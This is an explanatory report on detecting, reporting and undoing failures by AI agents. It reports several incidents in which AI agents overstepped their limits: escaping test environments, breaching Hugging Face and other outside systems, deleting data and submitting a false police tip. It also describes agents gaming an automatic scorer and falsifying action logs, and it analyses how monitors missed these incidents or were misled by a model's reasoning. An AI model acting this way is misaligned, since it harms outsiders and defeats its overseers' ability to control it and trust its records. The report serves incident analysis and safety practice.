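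| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for escapes from test environments | Caught, no figure | Caught, no figure | Caught, no figure |
| Live filters against cyberattacks | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Live check on actions in Claude Code | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
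| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Caught, no figure |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | No figure | Nothing flagged |

Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks have high recall but raise a great many false alarms, because the company designed them to block security work that could be misused. The test instructions alone were enough to trigger them, so the high recall is less impressive than it looks. The filters would also interrupt legitimate security tests, so Anthropic turns them off for such tests.

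The percentages are also not the chance of catching an incident. If a check independently blocked 7% of actions, it would almost certainly block at least one in a run of 100. But after a block in Claude Code, the agent can choose another action, and Claude Code involves the user only after three blocks in a row. Anthropic concluded that this check might not have reliably prevented harm in the research model's case. A single flag from the cyberattack filters, by contrast, is enough to end the session.

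The offline monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and treated the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. The research model's reasoning helped the monitor, which caught that incident only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it.

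A model's reasoning can therefore either help a monitor catch a failure or lead it to dismiss one. It would be sensible to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and to investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would take more computing power and produce more false alarms. Anthropic was working to make the offline monitor more robust, and in the meantime had added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents of this kind.

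### Why a replay flatters a monitor tuned afterwards

The only monitor in the table with an unqualified success is the one Anthropic built after the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company created it in August to detect when a model probes or escapes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitor then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a good design, but its success is to be expected because it was built to recognise a known event.

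Such a success can be misleading. Suppose the shop has one bad incident and its engineers try twenty new rules on the records. Each rule would catch any given failure only 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of them catches this incident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The shop keeps that rule and can truthfully say it would have caught the failure, but the rule will still miss nine out of ten future failures. Real engineers don't choose rules at random, but they face a milder form of the same problem whenever they adjust a monitor until it catches a past failure.

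The remedy is to freeze the monitor's settings and then test it on incidents that weren't used to design it. By this standard, the results for Anthropic's older monitors deserve more weight than those for the new one. The company's fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, could have been another test, but the published percentages cover only the first three incidents.

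Tests on recorded runs also can't show what an agent would do after a live monitor blocked an action. Anthropic partly addressed this by restarting models from the point of a block. In a limited number of trials, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Customers can learn more from trials like these than from a count of flags, because the trials show whether the damage would have stopped.

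### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search for further incidents, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts included the fourth incident, which dated from January.

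The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its own testing, training and other internal work, not from customers' conversations. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review in a second stage. A person spending five minutes on each of those would have needed about 380 working years.

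The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is evidence that such events were rare in Anthropic's records, and that a two-stage review can find them in a very large set. It is weaker evidence about other failures, because the first stage could have missed, for example, an agent that deleted the wrong files without going online. The result also does not rule out milder incidents. Finding four incidents that the company already knew about is a weak test of what share of incidents the review catches.

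The July search failed because it did not include the right records. A monitor can catch nearly every failure in the records it reads and still miss failures elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that, before the incidents, it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after testing.

A more serious gap of this kind affected Anthropic's safeguards against misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so finding the suspect exchanges later meant going back to the raw transcripts. An agent monitor could fail in the same way, and a vendor can guard against this by regularly sending a harmless test case through each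 route and confirming that the alarm arrives.

### Failures noticed late

Faults in ordinary service provide a different kind of evidence. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's postmortem that September, the first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

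Users noticed the decline first. The company's evaluations did not show it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. User complaints were therefore an essential part of the monitoring, although they were slow to reveal the problem. The privacy rules protect customers, but they make it more important for vendors to give users an easy way to submit bad examples.

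Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

| Failure | Approximate time until someone recognised it |
|---|---|
| Meta agent exposes data | 2 hours |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 8 days after the breach began |
| Bugs degrade Claude's answers | 3 weeks after the first bug |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | 7 months |

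These four cases reached the public partly because they were unusual, so they are not a representative sample. But they show that large AI companies, which have more expertise than almost any customer, can take days or months to notice a failure. They also suggest that two hours is not necessarily a good result. Two hours would be a short time to notice a slow run of wrong refunds, but a stranger could copy a great deal of exposed data in that time.

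Even when a monitor correctly flags a problem, people may fail to act on it. When Anthropic checked its training exercises, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false positives, and flawed exercises stayed in use for longer than they should have. Measurements of the software alone would count each of those flags as a success. Anthropic has since begun to tighten its criteria for dismissing a flag.

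### What nobody has measured

The biggest gap in these results is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a false alarm rate for ordinary work alongside its replay results. A customer therefore cannot tell whether the same settings would produce one false alarm a week or a thousand. The benchmarks also do not measure detection time in minutes or hours.

There is also little evidence on how well monitors catch everyday business mistakes. The attribution benchmarks use research questions and coding problems, and the vendors' replays involve break-ins. A monitor that detects an agent attacking a third party's server may still miss a $40 refund issued in error.

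No published study appears to have measured whether monitoring reduces customers' losses. Earlier detection probably helps when a failure does damage hour after hour. But false alarms have costs too, and the shop might trust the monitor too much and raise the agent's refund cap, which would make each missed failure more expensive.

A vendor planning to offer a new monitor to 2,000 shops could measure its effects by giving it to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, three months before the rest, and comparing the two groups' losses, detection times and staff hours. If each shop's agent handled 10,000 runs a month and 10 in a million failed, each group would have about 300 failures in that time, enough to reveal a large difference. A single shop would have about one failure every ten months and could learn almost nothing from it, so vendors are much better placed than their customers to run this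 test.

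## What happened when AI companies' own agents acted on outside systems?

No one has yet run such a trial, so the fullest evidence about noticing and reporting agent failures comes from incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic caused in 2026. In the most serious of them, agents taking cybersecurity tests left their intended environment and got into other organisations' systems.

A customer's agent, such as a shop's refund agent, would usually have more safeguards than the agents in these cases and fewer experts watching it. Each company here was both vendor and deployer, so it held the records, employed expert staff and could stop the agents without asking a customer. The companies ran the tests without many of their products' safeguards because they wanted to measure what the models could do.

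### OpenAI's warnings before and after the breach

The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August. It counts days from 11 July, when the agents first broke into Hugging Face.

| Date | Days from breach | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | −46 | An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules | None described |
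| 27 June | −14 | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to agents under test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | −6 | A second alert followed, after the agents' activity had made an internal service fail | Staff took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | −3 | Agents reached the internet again | None |
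| 11 to 13 July | 0 to 2 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19 July | 8 | A third alert concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face, and the companies made the connection |
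| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI disclosed its role | |

OpenAI took 55 days from the first sighting to understand what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The breach began 46 days after that sighting, so a firmer response before then could have prevented it.

In that earlier period OpenAI had warnings but did not escalate them far enough. The responders on 27 June already knew that agents were using shared software as a message board, so OpenAI did not need a more sensitive monitor to discover this. But more than a week later, after the second alert, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered. They approved fixes mainly for weaknesses in the software, and the tests restarted two days after the alert.

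From 8 July, the problem was a lack of alerts. The agents had internet access for 11 days before the third alert, and OpenAI's timeline lists no alerts during that time. Better monitoring could have made a large difference here, as the company's replay test also suggests.

The third alert came from agents' attempts to take over parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI describes these attempts as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Without them, OpenAI might have remained unaware of the breach for longer. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, since its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, but nobody can tell how long that would have taken.

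On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of the attack, although OpenAI was the source. Few people would have suspected their own test agents at that point, but OpenAI knew that its agents had got past its controls in May and June. A company that knows its agents have done this could reasonably check its own records whenever it hears of an unexplained attack elsewhere.

OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 Coordinated Universal Time, about five and a half hours after the third alert came at 12:03. In that time, agents gained further access to the company's systems. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but they found and stopped another version on 29 July. Even a company that controls the model, the servers and the agents may need days to be sure it has stopped everything.

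OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It does not explain the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, which is probably the decision other companies could learn most from. It says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such behaviour in training and testing.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had previously aimed its monitoring of agents' reasoning mainly at internal coding work. It has now extended this monitoring to training and testing, and intends to cover every task in which a model has tools. The new escalation process works as follows:

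1. A monitor detects worrying activity, and the system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment.
3. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In August the company was also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responded to the alert. Another protocol will specify which behaviour must be escalated, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

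The rule in step 3 makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test. The responders that day had found that the alarm was real, so the rule would have called for a pause if the system had treated the alert as severe. The alert concerned network scanning inside the company, and whether OpenAI would now put such an alert in the top severity category depends on definitions that it was still developing.

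The time limits of 30 minutes for notification and 30 for a decision seem well chosen for an attack like the one in July, but they would be far too long for an agent that deletes a database in ten seconds. In July, agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on the 11th and first ran their own commands on its servers at 16:07, about eleven and a half hours later. If a monitor had immediately detected that the agents had obtained the data, staff working within these limits would have paused the test more than ten hours before the agents ran those commands.

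The rule also means that staff will sometimes pause harmless research because they cannot rule out a problem in time. OpenAI has not published how often this happens. If it happens often, tired staff may start to dismiss alarms too readily, making the rule less protective than it appears.

Some researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

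### What independent reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI because the two days first planned were not enough. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for their analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

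They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of finding one another, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

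The difference matters for monitoring because agents with this aim have a reason to alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors see. The two statements could both be true if the monitors read a different record than the reviewers did, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The falsified records strengthen the case for activity logs that the agent can't reach.

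The researchers acknowledge two further weaknesses in the review. They could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. And because they had far too much material to read themselves, they relied heavily on agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse it. The analysis agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and the researchers cannot rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

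The review's scope is a greater limitation for anyone interested in detection. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's staff or tools noticed something on four occasions between May and 19 July, none of them from 7 to 13 July. The review's terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. The review is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't independently support the new escalation rules. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser.

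Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted other gaps in OpenAI's report. It omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own postmortem, and includes none of the actual agent messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. Wijk and colleagues partly fill the first gap, reporting that the instructions required agents to solve each task in one specified way and warned that other approaches would fail.

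Some of these omissions may be justified, since a detailed account of an attack can help the next attacker. But disclosing when staff learned of a problem and why they made their decisions could help other companies without that risk.

METR has since called for more thorough investigations of the worst incidents, led or reviewed by outside experts who can run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents misbehaving, for example by going against what users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results.

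### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor, Anthropic, to begin reviewing its own tests within days, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Learned of the breach from OpenAI's disclosure |
| 23 July | Began its review, found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity tests |
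| 24 July | Identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Notified the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Published its findings |

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three to four months. Anthropic found all three within two days of starting to look, and it attributes the search to OpenAI's report. This is one of the clearest pieces of evidence that publishing an incident can help other companies detect their own sooner, though it is a single case and Anthropic might have found the incidents anyway.

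Anthropic's failure was different from OpenAI's. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environments it was using, knew that the machines were connected to the internet, and Anthropic's account describes no earlier alarm that staff had dismissed. Each company could have checked the connection or watched the logs as the tests ran. When two organisations share a system, each can easily assume that the other is monitoring it.

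These incidents caused harm, though less than at Hugging Face. In the most serious case, Claude obtained a company's credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published harmful software to a public registry, and it ran on 15 outside systems. The registry's automatic security checks removed the software after about an hour, before Anthropic knew about the incident.

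In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the model was disposed to do). It withdrew that judgement in September. It now thinks that the models read the evidence in ways that let them justify carrying on, and that they were reckless. The company said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the analysis. Its September summary also says that one model deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post did not mention. By then Anthropic had also found the fourth incident, from January.

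The affected organisations needed to know which credentials Claude had taken and didn't need a theory of its motives, so Anthropic had reason not to wait. It would be better for companies to report what an agent did immediately and explain why later, marking the explanation as provisional until someone has tested it.

Anthropic resumed the tests after changing how they run. Its own new monitor ends a test first and alerts a person afterwards. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to several practices:

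- They should check that the environment is sealed before every test.
- They should state in the instructions what the model may and may not touch.
- They should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously.
- If a model goes beyond the permitted scope, the monitor should end the test and flag the event to a person.

This is faster than OpenAI's rule, which gives people up to half an hour to decide. It suits tests well, because a company running thousands of them loses little by ending one unnecessarily. A customer might lose much more if its agent were stopped halfway through paying suppliers.

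Anthropic has also agreed to a broader outside review than OpenAI's. METR's initial agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and may be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. These terms would allow METR to examine how Anthropic missed the incidents.

An outside tester may also be the first to notice a failure. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

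### A false tip to the police

By autumn, both companies were disclosing less dramatic failures. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, notes that OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies.

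Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises the cases. One model ran commands on a university's server after a public tool there gave an error. Another submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. A third had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In two cases Claude reached public data without paying the required fee. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

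The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip. The tip said the writer remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for broken rules or attempted break-ins could therefore have found nothing wrong. To catch this failure, it would have had to check whether the tip was true, or whether an agent in a test should have been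 sending it to the police.

A spam filter prevented the worst outcome. The police found the tip marked as spam in their website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They did not explain why the filter had caught it, but the reason may have been the blank name and contact fields. If so, a more complete false tip might have got through.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that, according to the police statement, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

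| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days |
| Notice | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days |
| Total | 18 July to 7 October | 81 days |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident "unacceptable". The actual delay was closer to three months, and Anthropic took 72 days, almost 90% of that time, to find the tip. A reporting deadline that runs from the day a company discovers an incident would therefore have shortened this delay only slightly.

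Nine days is still a long time to take to pass on a simple fact, and a false witness statement could have misled a murder inquiry in the meantime. Anthropic had notified the organisations in its July disclosure within three days of identifying those incidents. This time it may have needed to review other cases and decide whom to tell, but it could have told the police first.

ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company also updated its tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions on the web, and these blocked all the reported cases when it tried them. As with the earlier replay tests, success on known incidents is weak evidence that the tools would block the next one.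 Cutting off internet access is more convincing because it does not depend on recognising a bad action.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government also responded, with officials saying on the same day that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties.

### How the affected outsiders found out, and what help they got

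The table compares what the companies, the police and the press have said about each outsider.

| Outsider | How it found out | Time from harm to notice | Help it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It detected the breach itself, and contact with OpenAI established the source | 9 days to learn the source | Joint investigation, contributions to its postmortem, and access to OpenAI's models for defensive work |
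| Other services on which OpenAI's agents used customers' accounts | OpenAI said it was notifying their owners | Not published | OpenAI removed publicly accessible files that agents had left on one service |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure | Anthropic contacted them, although it had not yet reached one by 30 July | About three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic worked with the two it had reached to repair the damage |
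| Philadelphia police | Anthropic told them | 81 days | A meeting the next day |
| Other government agencies in the October report | Anthropic told them | Not published | None described beyond the notice |

Only Hugging Face is known to have discovered a serious failure on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that before the two companies made contact, Hugging Face's staff and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity and had begun reconstructing it with their own models. OpenAI was therefore too late to help contain the breach, but it could still help with recovery and learning. OpenAI could tell Hugging Face which credentials its own agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and OpenAI's list let it check whether it had missed any.

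The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the agent's activity. Anthropic's warning was probably the most valuable help for them, because a stolen password remains useful to a thief until its owner changes it. Anthropic could also show them what the agent had done, which mattered because they had not learned of it from their own records.

Smaller outsiders are less certain to be told when an agent affects them. On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners, so the account holders might hear only if the services told them.

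Confidentiality also makes it harder to check a company's account of an incident. Anthropic left most of the organisations in its October report unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement that the cases had minimal real-world impact if they can't identify the organisations affected. They can check it in the Philadelphia case, because the police published their own account. The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the effect, but thought the incident was more serious than Anthropic's judgement suggested.

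None of these outsiders had agreed to take part in a test, and all of them had to spend staff time finding out what had happened or fixing it. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Anthropic's July disclosure mentions paying them for that time.

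## How can an agent's actions be stopped and undone?

Agents can keep running after staff believe they have stopped them all, as happened in OpenAI's July incident. Stopping an agent takes more than closing its program, because its passwords still work afterwards and any jobs it has started keep running.

### Stopping an agent

Suppose the shop's staff notice that the refund agent is paying people who returned nothing. They should first pause the agent, which blocks new actions but keeps its memory and records. A pause can leave a task half done, with the money sent but the refund not yet recorded on the order, so someone has to list the unfinished tasks before the agent restarts.

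Next, the staff withdraw the agent's credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let it use other systems. This protects the shop if the pause fails or a second copy of the agent is running. They need to cancel every credential the agent could have read, including any they never meant to give it. In the PocketOS case of April 2026, a coding agent found a token on the user's computer and used it to delete the company's database at Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process did not make clear which to choose.

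The staff must then stop work that the agent has already handed on, because it can continue after the pause. The agent may have put 200 refunds in a payment queue, scheduled a nightly job or started sub-agents, which each handle part of the task. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a system that records which steps depend on which others. When a step fails, the system rolls back or replans only the later steps that relied on it.

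Finally, the staff should copy the activity log and the damaged data before they repair anything, because a repair can overwrite both. The copies may help with both recovery and the investigation. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad describes losing a business's bookings and financial records, which had no backup. The customer had copied the database's files before restarting anything, and was trying to rebuild the lost tables from the log of changes in those files.

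A vendor can build all four steps into one control so that the shop doesn't have to hunt for passwords and queues during an emergency.

### Which actions can be undone?

Once the agent has stopped, the shop's options depend on what the agent did.

| Kind of action | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent changes a product's description | Restore the saved description |
| Compensable | The agent charges a customer twice | Refund the second charge, although the customer was short of money for a time |
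| Irreversible | The agent emails a customer's address to a stranger | None, though the shop can limit further harm |

Some irreversible actions are less damaging than they first appear. For example, the shop can change a leaked password, though not a leaked home address or medical record.

Engineers have long handled compensable actions with a method called a saga. Each step in a task is paired with a compensating step, and if the task fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For example, if an agent charges a card and reserves a kettle but then fails to book a courier, the software releases the kettle and refunds the card. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM applies this method to AI agents and writes the compensating steps when it plans the task.

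The line between reversible and compensable is stricter than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

If the agent cuts the price of a $40 kettle to $4, the shop can restore the price in seconds. But the third condition fails if a customer has already bought one at $4.

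Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools that do more than read information, they put 115 (57%) in the most severe class. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers re-rated a sample, again with AI help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were more severe. The share of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, and a vendor should test whether a tool's actions can be undone before relying on a label that says they can.

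### How much can a backup restore?

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment. Organisations that rely on snapshots usually set two limits. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent work they are willing to lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective is the longest they are willing to wait for the system to be restored.

Suppose the shop takes 30 orders an hour, re-entering a lost order costs $5 in staff time, and each hour of closure costs $600. An agent deletes the database just before 6 p.m. The daily backup ran at midnight, and an hourly backup would have run at 5 p.m.

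| Backup | Restoration time | Orders lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4 hours | 540 | $5,100 |
| Daily | 1 hour | 540 | $3,300 |
| Hourly | 4 hours | 30 | $2,550 |
| Hourly | 1 hour | 30 | $750 |

More frequent backups save the shop $2,550 here, however long restoration takes, and faster restoration saves $1,800. A shop with fewer orders and a higher cost of closure would do better to speed up restoration first.

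The example assumes someone notices the deletion at once. Failures noticed later are harder to undo because the backups also copy the damage. According to *Backups*, Railway keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. If an agent corrupts customer records and the shop notices after ten days, every remaining daily copy contains the corruption. The last clean weekly copy could date from a week before the failure, so restoring it would discard up to 17 days of work. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer complains that, by Railway's explanation, the database was already empty when it was backed up.

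Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss by storing every change as well as periodic copies. According to Railway's documentation, the customer can then return to any moment in the stored period, such as the minute before the agent's first bad command. The customer must have turned the feature on beforehand. Recovery also undoes good changes along with bad ones, so the shop would still lose any real orders placed after that minute.

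Delayed deletion is simpler. After a delete command, the system hides the data but keeps it for a set period in case someone objects. This uses some extra storage and can conflict with a customer's wish to have personal data erased promptly, but it is one of the best protections against an agent that deletes something in seconds, provided that it covers every route to deletion. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions made through its website, but the agent at PocketOS used an older programming interface that deleted data immediately.

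Backups also need to be kept where the agent cannot reach them. If one password can delete both the database and its backups, the backups protect against a broken disk but not against an agent that has the password. The safest arrangement is to keep them in a separate account whose credentials the agent never sees.

### Research on undo for agents

Researchers have paid little attention to undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

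Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. An agent could therefore act first and let a person check afterwards, as long as the person can reverse the result. Their prototype can do this for databases in two ways:

- The software holds a change open until the user accepts or cancels it. The database itself guarantees the undo, but other users may have to wait.
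- The language model writes an undo command to go with each action. Other users can carry on working, but the undo command may be wrong, so the software first tries both commands on a small mock database.

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Patil and colleagues limit the possible damage from these actions in advance, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it. Their paper describes a design and gives no measured success rate.

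*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services. An undo agent lists the actions taken in each attempted repair. If the attempt leaves the service in a worse state, the undo agent reverses all the actions and the system tries something else. On two sets of test faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the system succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents.

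Chen and colleagues consider the ability to undo and retry a key reason for this success. But they compared whole systems, so some of the gain may come from other parts of the design. The agents also worked on computing systems where most changes can be reversed by an opposite change, unlike a shop's payments and emails. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists several repair agents in commercial use and warns that every report of their success comes from the operators that built them.

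*POLAR* works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect it while deciding whether to approve the action. With STRATUS, a person can examine the rollback only after it has run. Seeing the plan beforehand seems useful, since a missing or implausible plan is a good reason to refuse approval.

An agent's memory can also stop matching the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always return an agent's memory to an earlier state, but can only partly restore the outside world. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, restores an agent's long-term memory but does not try to undo effects on other companies' services. If the shop restores the agent's memory to 11 a.m. but cannot take back a refund from 11:30, the agent may pay it again. If the shop restores the order records but not the agent's memory, that memory may wrongly show that an order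 has already been dealt with.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory and working environment together, and keeps a separate record of what the agent learned from earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) likewise separates facts that were true only during the abandoned attempt from lessons that remain useful. For payments and messages, the safest approach is probably to keep a permanent list of outside effects that the agent must check before it retries anything. Waghmare and Sufi describe a system called ACRFence that takes a similar approach.

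### What happens when somebody else has changed the data?

Waghmare and Sufi also ran some of the most practical tests of undoing an agent's actions. In one set of 48 trials, an agent's tool edited a file, and in some trials a second writer then changed the same file. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

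They found the same problem in a database. Removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A vendor that tests its undo feature by comparing the system before the agent acts with the system after the undo would count this as a complete success. The tests should therefore include other people's changes, especially for an agent that works alongside staff.

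In one test, reversibility ratings did not reduce approval requests compared with a cruder rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The hope for such ratings is that agents could do reversible work freely and ask for approval less often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times and the cruder rule 1,895 times. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed only one request, because few of the recorded actions qualified.

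The more detailed rules stopped the harmful action for approval in all 29 attack runs where the researchers could identify it, compared with 18 for the cruder rule. They caught the other 11 by treating a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read other data. These results support using the ratings to catch leaks, but they don't show that ratings would spare staff any work. An agent with many private files to edit might benefit more.

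### Undo features in products

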